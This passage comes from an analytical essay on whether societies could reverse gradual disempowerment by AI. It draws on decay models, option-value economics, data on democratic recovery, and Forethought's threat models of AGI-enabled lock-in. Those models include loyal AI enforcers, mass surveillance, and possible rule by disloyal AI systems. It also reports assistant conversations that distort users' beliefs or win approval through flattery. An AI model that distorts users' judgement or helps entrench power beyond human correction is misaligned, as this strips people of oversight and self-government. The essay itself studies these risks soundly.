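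Now suppose that the harm also wears away the society's ability to correct it, so that the chance itself shrinks by 5% a year. It is 3% in the first year, 2.85% in the second and 2.71% in the third. However long the society lasts, these chances add up to only 0.03/0.05, or 0.6. The probability that correction never comes is

P(never) = exp(−h/s)

where h is the starting chance and s is the rate at which it shrinks. With h = 0.03 and s = 0.05, this is exp(−0.6), or about 55%. If the chance shrinks by only 1% a year, it is exp(−3), or about 5%.

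| Yearly chance of correction | Corrected within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 100 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 3% | 26% | 59% | 95% | 0% |
| Starts at 3%, shrinks by 1% a year | 25% | 54% | 85% | 5% |
| Starts at 3%, shrinks by 5% a year | 21% | 37% | 45% | 55% |

When correction may never come, the average toll has no upper limit, because the losses in those cases continue for as long as the society does. Delay also becomes more dangerous. With a steady 3% yearly chance of correction, a society that has failed for twenty years is as likely to correct the harm eventually as it was at the start. If that chance instead shrinks by 5% a year, twenty years of failure raise the probability of never correcting the harm from 55% to 80%.

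A harm can stay uncorrected forever only if the yearly chance of correcting it shrinks towards zero. If that chance fell to 0.3% and stayed there, correction would still be certain eventually, but it would take another 333 years on average. For anyone alive at the time, that would hardly differ from lock-in, a state of affairs that is very likely to last for an extremely long time.

### Could the chance of correction rise instead?

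The yearly chance of correcting the earlier harms almost certainly rose over time. The evidence against lead was much stronger in 1979 than in 1925, and each new study made action more likely. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh leave out this kind of response. He argues that they describe feedback that worsens the danger but hardly any that slows it down, and that they treat the public as onlookers.

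People have often fought technologies that threatened their livelihoods. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811–12, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička points out that the workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. He also doubts that events would unfold the same way everywhere, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions.

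AI could itself help people notice harms, for example by quickly pooling scattered studies like the early ones on infant sleeping position. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing better forecasting tools and AI delegates that would represent people's interests.

In the model, these responses counteract the loss of influence. If growing alarm raised the yearly chance of correction by 4% a year while lost influence lowered it by 5%, the chance would shrink by only about 1% a year, and the probability of never correcting the harm would be about 5% instead of 55%. If alarm raised the chance faster than lost influence lowered it, the harm would certainly be corrected eventually.

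Jedlička is right that gradual disempowerment is not inevitable, but his examples give weaker support to the view that resistance would succeed. He acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and AI may end that need. He also expects people whose jobs depend on the AI industry to organise in its defence. The Chinese government's tight control of AI companies may slow the spread of AI, but it doesn't give Chinese citizens a way to correct their government.

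*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI agents, raises a simpler objection to the worry about disempowerment: humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect voting to continue, but they doubt it will have much effect once governments can manage without the voters. *Token Taxes* concludes from the same doubt that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so.

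### What would have to be measured

Choosing between the rows of the table would require measuring how fast the chance of correction is changing. Counting corrections would take too long. Even if researchers could follow 100 separate harms for ten years, they should expect about 26 corrections if the chance stayed steady and 21 if it shrank by 5% a year, a difference that luck alone could easily produce.

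Tracking the things that give people influence is more practical. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring labour's and AI's shares of the economy, the fraction of major business decisions that AI systems make, and the proportion of popular content that humans create. For politics, they suggest measuring how complex new laws are and how effectively democratic procedures change outcomes. It would also help to record each year how much government revenue comes from taxes on people's work, and how long governments take to act on a well-documented harm from AI.

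These measures would show a trend, but nobody knows how to use them to estimate the chance of correction. If labour's share of the economy fell from 60% to 50%, democracy might function almost as well as before, or governments might already be less responsive. There may also be a threshold below which influence disappears quickly, in which case a steady trend would be falsely reassuring. Kulveit and colleagues list finding such thresholds as an open research question.

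### The value of keeping options open

Economists showed in 1974 that irreversible choices call for extra caution when better information is expected. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions about developing natural land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A government can postpone clearing an old forest but cannot undo it.

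Suppose a society is deciding whether to adopt a technology. Adopting now yields a benefit of 4 in the first period. In the second period, the technology yields either +10 or −14, with equal probability, and everybody learns which at the start of that period.

| | Adopt now | Wait, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Society can undo adoption | 4 + ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 9 | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 |
| Society cannot undo adoption | 4 + ½ × 10 − ½ × 14 = 2 | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 |

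The society should adopt the technology at once if it can abandon it after learning that it is harmful, but should wait if it can't, even though the technology and the odds are the same in both cases.

A common mistake is to replace the uncertain future with its average. The average of +10 and −14 is −2, so adopting now seems to be worth 4 − 2 = 2, which beats the 0 from never adopting, and the society goes ahead. Henry proved that such reasoning leads to irreversible choices too often. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) explains that this result does not assume people dislike risk. Waiting is valuable because it allows a better-informed decision. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a guide for cost-benefit analysts, measures this value as how much more waiting is worth than the best immediate commitment. Here that is 5 − 2 = 3.

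Whether a society can undo its adoption of AI depends partly on who would have to undo it. A company that uses AI to draft letters can go back to human writers fairly easily. Once a profession has stopped training new members, going back may take a generation. If a government has used AI to replace the soldiers who might have refused an order, its citizens may be unable to reverse the change. Steps that remove people's ability to reverse other steps therefore deserve the most caution.

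### When waiting is the wrong choice

By waiting, the society in the example gives up 4 in the first period. If the technology yielded more than 7 in that period, adopting it now would be better even though nobody could undo the decision. Waiting caused a similar loss when patients died while American regulators studied new drugs.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that the result also assumes that information arrives by itself. Sometimes people learn about a technology only by using it. If that were true in the example, waiting would teach the society nothing and be worth 0, so adopting now, which is worth 2, would be better. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, finds that fast adoption of AI can be best because it reveals harms sooner, especially if society can reverse the adoption. When adoption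 is irreversible, some caution is again better in his model.

In Gans's model, a small trial can easily miss a harm because the chance of detecting it is proportional to the scale of use. A trial at a tenth of full scale would miss a real harm nine times out of ten. After a trial with no bad news, the probability of harm would still be 47%, which is too high to justify full adoption in this example. If the same trial revealed everything, it would be worth 0.4 + ½ × 10 − ½ × 1.4 = 4.7, nearly as much as waiting for free information. Gradual disempowerment is probably a harm that a small trial would miss, because a few firms that replace their staff do not change how a government treats its citizens.

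Other economists recommend a middle course. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that gradual adoption is best when society learns about the risks over time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. They prove that regulators who do not know what a company knows or wants get the best guaranteed result by capping how fast a technology can expand and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. A cap also allows time to develop safeguards, but it works only while regulators can enforce it, and gradual disempowerment might take that power away.

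Waiting can also have irreversible effects. In the OECD guide's example, a country cannot recover the money it spends on cutting emissions, but if it waits for better science, it allows warming that it cannot undo. A country that is cautious about AI might fall permanently behind. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least influence.

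A society that intends to pause still has to choose when. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a fixed period of additional safety research. A later pause may achieve more, because stronger AI models can make the research more productive and its results have less time to go out of date. But until the pause, society faces the earlier dangers without those results, and by then the existing models may be too dangerous to study safely.

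It is unclear how much the value of waiting matters in practice. The OECD guide describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which this value was positive but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. But in a survey about cleaning up an Iowa lake, giving up the chance to learn more accounted for over 75% of what people would otherwise have paid, though only 158 people took part. Neither case involved losing the power to make later decisions.

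### Is AI already weakening correction?

The evidence so far is thin and mixed. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied individual judgement, on which science, juries and elections all depend. They used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for ones that could leave a user with false beliefs or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant.

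Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But AI assistants have hundreds of millions of users, so even this low rate could affect many people. Some users acted on conspiracy theories that the assistant had endorsed. Others later regretted sending messages that it had written for them.

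In feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, the share of moderate or severe cases seemed to rise, particularly after May 2025. The kind of people who give feedback may have changed over that time, so this is weak evidence of a trend. More worryingly, users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. If people like answers that weaken their judgement, companies that compete for users have a reason to provide them.

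The study provides little information about politics, because most of the problem cases concerned matters such as relationships and health. Two of its four researchers worked for Anthropic when it was published, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. AI systems have also become harder to oversee, because they increasingly solve difficult problems without reasoning that people can read.

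Elections offer more encouraging evidence. Before the American midterms of November 2026, technology companies put large sums into super PACs, political groups that can spend without limit on campaigns. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that crypto and AI companies spent $250 million in total. Their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by the next morning. They had spent $74.7 million on the races they lost and $28.3 million on those they won.

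Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over AI data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress. Jedlička expected this kind of public resistance.

The defeat of AI money was less complete than these results suggest. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) describes how AI super PACs had changed their tactics because voters of both parties were hostile. Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's analysis, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), says that only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Much of the money that White counted on the losing side therefore probably came from crypto companies.

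AI groups spent far more in the primaries, where each party chooses its candidates. They spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's state legislature. He lost in June, though nobody can tell whether the money decided the race, and he says the spending drew attention to AI. The largest network, Leading the Future, also passed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog group alleges this broke disclosure rules, which exist so voters can see who is trying to influence them.

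American voters could still defeat well-funded candidates in the 2026 midterms, but they also still did most of the country's work and paid most of its taxes. Kulveit and colleagues expect voters to lose influence as their share of both falls, so the midterms could not test the main part of their argument.

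## How often entrenched power has been reversed

About half of the world's slides towards autocracy since 1900 were reversed within a few years of ending. The figure comes from V-Dem, a research project that uses expert judgements to score democracy in nearly every country from 0 to 1. Its data offer the best available test of the fear that people who lose control of their government will never regain it. But every ruler in the data depended on human soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and AI might end that dependence.

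### Counting U-turns

Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, looked for cases in which a substantial fall in a country's score led to a substantial rise. V-Dem now calls these U-turns. The rise must start within five years of the end of the fall and be partly a reaction to the fall. In Zambia, for example, the ruling party clamped down on free speech and assembly, and an opposition that had organised in response won the 2021 election. Ghana's move towards democracy in 1992 does not count, because it came a decade after the last coup, by which time the new rulers had reshaped the country's institutions.

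The team found 98 U-turns in 65 countries between 1900 and 2022, meaning that 48% of all declines in democracy were reversed. Over the last 30 years the share was 70%. In 93% of U-turns, the country regained or exceeded its earlier democracy score. The journal version of *When autocratization is reversed* (2025) gives similar figures of 52%, 73% and 90%.

Democracies seldom stop a decline before they break down. The V-Dem Institute reports that 46% of the declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023 were reversed after democracy had broken down. Capacity4dev's *U-turns*, a summary of the same research, reports that only 11% stopped before a breakdown.

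A country can also make a U-turn without being a democracy at the start or the end of it. In Tunisia, President Saïed seized extra powers in 2021 and then held elections that most parties boycotted. The return of elections raised the country's score enough to count as a U-turn, which Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) call "technical" in *Democracy Report 2026*.

In data for the end of 2025, 44 countries were sliding towards autocracy and 18 were moving towards democracy, 10 of them reversing an earlier slide. The 44 sliding countries held 41% of the world's people, and the 18 moving towards democracy held 5%. Twenty years earlier, 12 countries were sliding towards autocracy and 27 were moving towards democracy.

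### Recoveries that did not last

Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, used V-Dem's data to test whether U-turns that returned a country to democracy lasted. A recovery passed if the country's democracy score then went five years without falling by more than 0.05. Before 1994, 82% passed. Of the 21 recoveries since then, five ended too recently to judge, and only two of the other 16, Mali and Malawi, passed. Both countries stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

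This test is strict, because a country can lose 0.05 points and still be much freer than it was under the previous government. The Maldives, for instance, has slipped since 2023 but remains well above its level before the recovery. Even so, the test's strictness is unlikely to fully explain a drop in the pass rate from about four in five to about one in eight.

Bianchi and colleagues give several reasons why recoveries often don't last. Outgoing rulers leave loyal judges and officials behind, as in Poland, where the constitutional court obstructed the government that took office in 2023. New leaders often keep the excessive powers they inherit. Western governments also spend less than they did on supporting democracy abroad. The researchers warn that each authoritarian episode may make the next recovery less likely, as in the previous section's model of a shrinking chance of correction. They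 do not measure this effect, and V-Dem's figures show that U-turns have become more common, so power seems to have become easier to win back, though harder to keep.

The most striking recent reversal was in Hungary, where Viktor Orbán governed for 16 years. V-Dem had classed the country as an autocracy since 2018 and recorded a fall of 0.451 in its score, the largest of any decline under way at the time that had not followed a recent period of democratisation. In April 2026 the opposition party Tisza won 55.3% of the vote and 141 of 199 seats, on a turnout of 79%. *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a campaigners' account, credits the win to about 2,500 local groups and a leader who visited more than 700 towns and villages. It also says Orbán's AI-generated propaganda flopped, though campaigners have an interest in saying so.

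Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, argues that undoing the damage will be harder for Hungary's new prime minister than defeating Orbán was. Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, found that by September the government was moving ahead energetically, despite occasional stumbles.

The European Union also had some influence, since it had frozen €16.4 billion in funds for Hungary. Democracy Digest's *International support can fuel democratic resurgence* describes research on eight other recent cases, which found that limits on the executive, mass protest, a united opposition and foreign support all seemed to help. All four depend on people the ruler cannot ignore or replace.

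### Black voters in the American South

Some reversals take much longer than V-Dem's five-year rule allows. From about 1890 to 1965, white-run state governments in the American South kept most Black citizens from voting. The Constitution had forbidden racial limits on the vote since 1870, so the states used poll taxes, literacy tests that officials could grade as they liked, and whites-only primaries. Mississippi adopted its restrictions in 1890, and by 1908 all eleven states of the former Confederacy had adopted similar ones.

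| Share of eligible Black adults registered to vote | Mississippi | Louisiana |
|---|---|---|
| Before the restrictions | 67% (1867) | about 90% (1897) |
| Soon after them | 6% (1892) | about 1% (1904) |
| Just before the Voting Rights Act of 1965 | 7% | 32% |
| Two years after it | 60% | 59% |

The first two rows cover only men, because women could not yet vote. In Louisiana the number of registered Black men fell from 130,334 to 1,342 in about seven years, although some of the earlier registrations were probably fraudulent.

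The usual remedies failed at first. A bill for federal supervision of elections passed the House of Representatives in 1890 but died in the Senate. In 1903 the Supreme Court refused to make Alabama register Jackson Giles, a Black man from Montgomery, and thousands of others to vote. Justice Holmes reasoned that if a state and its people had committed a great political wrong, the remedy had to come from them or from the political branches of the national government, but Giles and the others could not vote for either.

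An estimated 3% of Black adults in the South were registered to vote in 1940, 12% in 1947, 29% in 1960, 43% in 1964 and 62% in 1968. About two-thirds of this increase came before the Voting Rights Act of 1965, helped by a 1944 Supreme Court ruling against white primaries and by years of registration drives. In Mississippi, almost all of the increase came after the act suspended literacy tests and let federal officials register voters.

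The people who reversed the exclusion all had some power that southern governments could not take away. About six million Black southerners moved north and west between 1910 and 1970, to states where they could vote and where politicians wanted their support. Those who stayed could withhold their money. Most bus passengers in Montgomery were Black, so their boycott of 1955–56 cost the company most of its fares. In March 1965 television showed police beating marchers in Selma, Alabama, and five months later Congress passed the Voting Rights Act. Most southern members opposed it, but they were a minority.

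Black southerners who were denied the vote received no redress for the intervening years. A man who turned 21 in Louisiana in 1900 would have been 86 when the Voting Rights Act passed in 1965. About 150,000 of the South's 5 million Black adults were registered to vote in 1940; at the 1968 registration rate, about 3.1 million would have been. No Black southerner sat in Congress between March 1901 and January 1973. In *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South*, the economist Suresh Naidu (2012) compared neighbouring counties on either side of state borders. He estimated that the voting restrictions cut the number of teachers per pupil in Black schools by 10 to 23%, and that Black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15% of their annual income.

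The case shows that a group can regain power after losing nearly all of its formal influence for three generations. But that recovery relied on a national government and on states in the North, where the exclusion did not apply. If people everywhere lost influence to AI at the same time, there would be no unaffected region to help them regain it.

### Four routes that AI might close

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines why governments have fallen in the past and whether they would still fall once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They argue that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursues fixed goals for millions of years, but they leave open how likely this is.

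The argument rests on two large assumptions: that people learn how to make AI systems reliably loyal to a chosen goal, and that a single institution gains unchallenged military and economic power, perhaps because most of the world's powers agree to set it up.

Finnveden and colleagues first consider foreign intervention as a route to reversal. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because other states defeated it. Foreign countries can also weaken a regime by example, and the paper cites an argument that Soviet officials lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were visibly richer and happier. A world government would face neither threat, because there would be no foreign countries. The obvious objection is that no such government is in sight and the strongest countries are rivals. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a world government has been technically possible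 only recently, so its absence so far is weak evidence about the future. That is fair, but for now foreign countries can still help reverse entrenched power.

The second route is the ageing and death of rulers. A successor may have different ideas, and by one account this was by far the main source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Medicine might end ageing, and AI systems do not age. If copies of an AI system existed in many places, no accident or assassin could destroy it. However, an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues cite against their own case, suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer, evidently because most lose power in some other way first.

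Sandberg's result is less reassuring than it looks, because any one of the four routes is enough to remove a regime. Suppose each route has a 3% chance of doing so in a given year (an invented figure).

| Routes still open | Yearly chance of losing power | Average time in power |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 12% | 8 years |
| Three | 9% | 11 years |
| Two | 6% | 17 years |
| One | 3% | 33 years |
| None | 0% | No limit |

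Closing one of the routes by which a regime can end prolongs its rule by less than three years, which is close to what Sandberg found for ageing. But we cannot use evidence gathered while other routes were open to predict what would happen if all of them closed, because rule could then become permanent. By the same reasoning, a single open route is enough to end any regime eventually, though this may take longer than a lifetime.

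The third route is technical and social change. Farming made societies more hierarchical, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues expect such upheavals to end once people have invented every important technology. Even before then, a dominant group with enough loyal AI systems could outweigh any advantage a new technology gave its opponents, or could ban research altogether.

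An AI system's goals might still shift as it learns about a changing world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting an unaltered early copy to judge hard cases, having other AI systems supervise the ones in use, and taking majority votes among many copies. Voting removes random errors, but copies of one system may share a flaw and all vote for the same mistake. Finnveden and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that drift could be prevented in a society that gives up progress entirely, but its rulers would have to want stagnation.

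Internal revolt is the way of reversing entrenched power most relevant to gradual disempowerment, because loyal AI soldiers and administrators would not refuse orders as human ones sometimes do. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the troops he sent to parliament held back, and lawmakers voted the order down within hours. A government with loyal AI systems could also watch everybody, although Finnveden and colleagues think it might only need to control the most dangerous weapons and unauthorised space travel to stay in power.

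They suggest that watching everyone would be affordable. In 2022, renting chips that together did roughly as much computing as a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so using that much computing to watch one person would have cost $87,600 a year. They cite falls in the price of computing of between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, which would bring the yearly cost per person to between $290 and $14,600 ten years later. For eight billion people, the higher figure would be about equal to the world's current yearly output, and the lower one about 2% of it. It is therefore not clear that constantly watching everyone would be affordable, unless AI also makes the world much richer, as they expect.

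The best objection is that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI system will pursue the goals its makers intend, so a ruler who replaced human guards with AI might still face a mutiny. Finnveden and colleagues think this problem is easier for a dominant institution, which could use slow and expensive methods because it would have no competitors. They add that if people fail to solve it, the likely result is rule by disloyal AI systems. The problem therefore makes a permanent human dictatorship less likely, but it gives ordinary people no way to regain power.

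### From ten years to ten thousand

The philosopher William MacAskill builds on this argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), adding that future rulers could design the beings who succeed them. Most new minds would probably be AI systems whose preferences somebody had chosen, and parents might one day choose their children's preferences too. A dictator would not need secret police if all his subjects had been designed to admire him.

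MacAskill also expects AI advice to prevent the mistakes that have often brought rulers down. In Costa Rica in 1948, for example, the government annulled an election it had lost and set off a civil war, after which the country became more democratic. A ruler with good forecasts might have accepted the result or prepared better for the war.

MacAskill argues that even without a world government, the balance of power could freeze if defending territory became much easier than attacking it. Past advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, did not last. He thinks advanced technology might make such an advantage permanent, especially between distant star systems, though this is much more speculative than the rest of his argument.

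His most useful idea for judging slow changes is "lock-in escape velocity". A group that is secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. It would never need a plan for permanent rule, and the point of no return could come long before anyone had the technology to make rule permanent.

Rulers could stay in power for centuries even if they were certain to lose it eventually. Suppose the first period of their rule lasts 10 years, each later period is twice as long as the one before, and they have a 90% chance of surviving each one. They would have a 59% chance of still being in power after five periods, or 310 years, and a 35% chance after ten periods, or 10,230 years. Their chance of lasting more than 600 years would be slightly better than even.

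How hard entrenched power is to reverse depends on whether each period in power leads to a longer one. Orbán rewrote Hungary's constitution and election rules, filled its courts with allies and brought much of its press under friendly owners, and still lost office after 16 years. Because human voters and a human opposition removed him, his defeat is stronger evidence that entrenchment is difficult today than that it would be difficult with AGI.

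MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that events this century will fix important features of the very long-term future. He expects a drop of about a third in uncertainty about how well that future will go, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This estimate is his personal judgement, not the output of a model. He supports it partly by comparing history to a roulette wheel, which spins wildly until the ball settles. The comparison shows that a long period of instability can end, but it is not evidence that it will.

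Finnveden and colleagues make a similar but more careful argument that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a state it can't leave will eventually enter one. By the same reasoning, a harm with a fixed chance each year of being corrected will eventually be corrected, unless the society gets trapped first. Which is more likely to come first depends on which chance is larger, and nobody has good estimates of either.

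### The case for expecting a fight

Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual loss leave out the forces that would slow it. Besides pointing to past strikes and riots, he argues that the expectation of powerful AI can itself change what happens. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. A prediction can also prevent what it describes, since people who believe that AI will take their power away may, if there are enough of them, stop it while they still can. Jedlička calls the point at which such reactions redirect AI's development a "social singularity", and he thinks it could come before the technical breakthrough that people fear.

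This seriously challenges the comparison with slow harms. Most people who breathed lead or asbestos dust learned of the danger only after they had been harmed, whereas people are arguing about AI while they still have jobs and votes. If the chance of correction shrinks over time, an early reaction is worth far more than a late one. Jedlička adds that revolutions surprise even the people who take part in them, so a society can look passive for years before it revolts. A forecast that only extends present trends would miss such a revolt.

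But early warnings don't always lead to early action. Yandell Henderson predicted in 1925 that leaded petrol would spread before the public recognised the danger, and it spread anyway. Jedlička also concedes that a failed revolt may strengthen the existing order, delaying change for decades or settling a society's path for good. He warns against survivorship bias, which means judging the odds only from the survivors. We can still study the societies that escaped earlier traps, but their survival is weak evidence of how societies would fare against AI systems cleverer than people.

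Some people may not want to resist. Jedlička describes a study in which children formed strong bonds with simple robots within days and turned to them for comfort when their mothers left. People who grow up attached to AI systems may defend them. Others may rebel because they feel controlled, and he does not claim to know which reaction would prevail.

A separate objection is that concentrated power is much older than AI. For most of recorded history, kings, landowners and slaveholders ruled people who had no vote and few rights. Russian serfdom in its full legal form lasted from 1649 to 1861. If the descendants of serfs could gain political power, a new loss of influence need not be permanent either.

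People have risen from very weak positions in the past, but largely where rulers needed their work, taxes or military service, or feared a revolt. We cannot tell from this history what would happen if rulers no longer depended on the people they ruled. Two centuries of serfdom is also too long to count as a tolerable delay.

### Concern and correction in 2026

Jedlička is right that people are reacting. In October 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC reported that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike outside company offices and tried to corrupt the data that AI systems learn from. In the November midterms, voters defeated many of the candidates backed by AI and crypto companies. Jedlička acknowledges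 that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI.

Behaviour can lag far behind the concern that opinion polls measure, as it did with smoking after 1964. Using less AI may be harder than quitting cigarettes in one respect, because a worker or firm that gives it up alone may lose out to competitors that keep using it.

New state laws go further by imposing duties on the companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require such reports within 72 hours. An Illinois law will require independent audits starting in 2028.

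These laws mainly help a society notice harm, which is valuable because much of the toll of earlier slow harms came from noticing them late. But the laws focus on accidents and catastrophic misuse. A company could obey all of them, and have no incident to report, while its customers replaced most of their staff. The penalties are also light. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough for the full rules to apply.

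Correcting gradual disempowerment would have to keep people's influence from shrinking, for instance by reserving certain decisions for humans or giving citizens a secure share of the income from AI. As a small example, the 2023 Hollywood writers' contract limits how studios may use AI in scripts. The writers won it by striking for nearly five months, while the studios still needed them.
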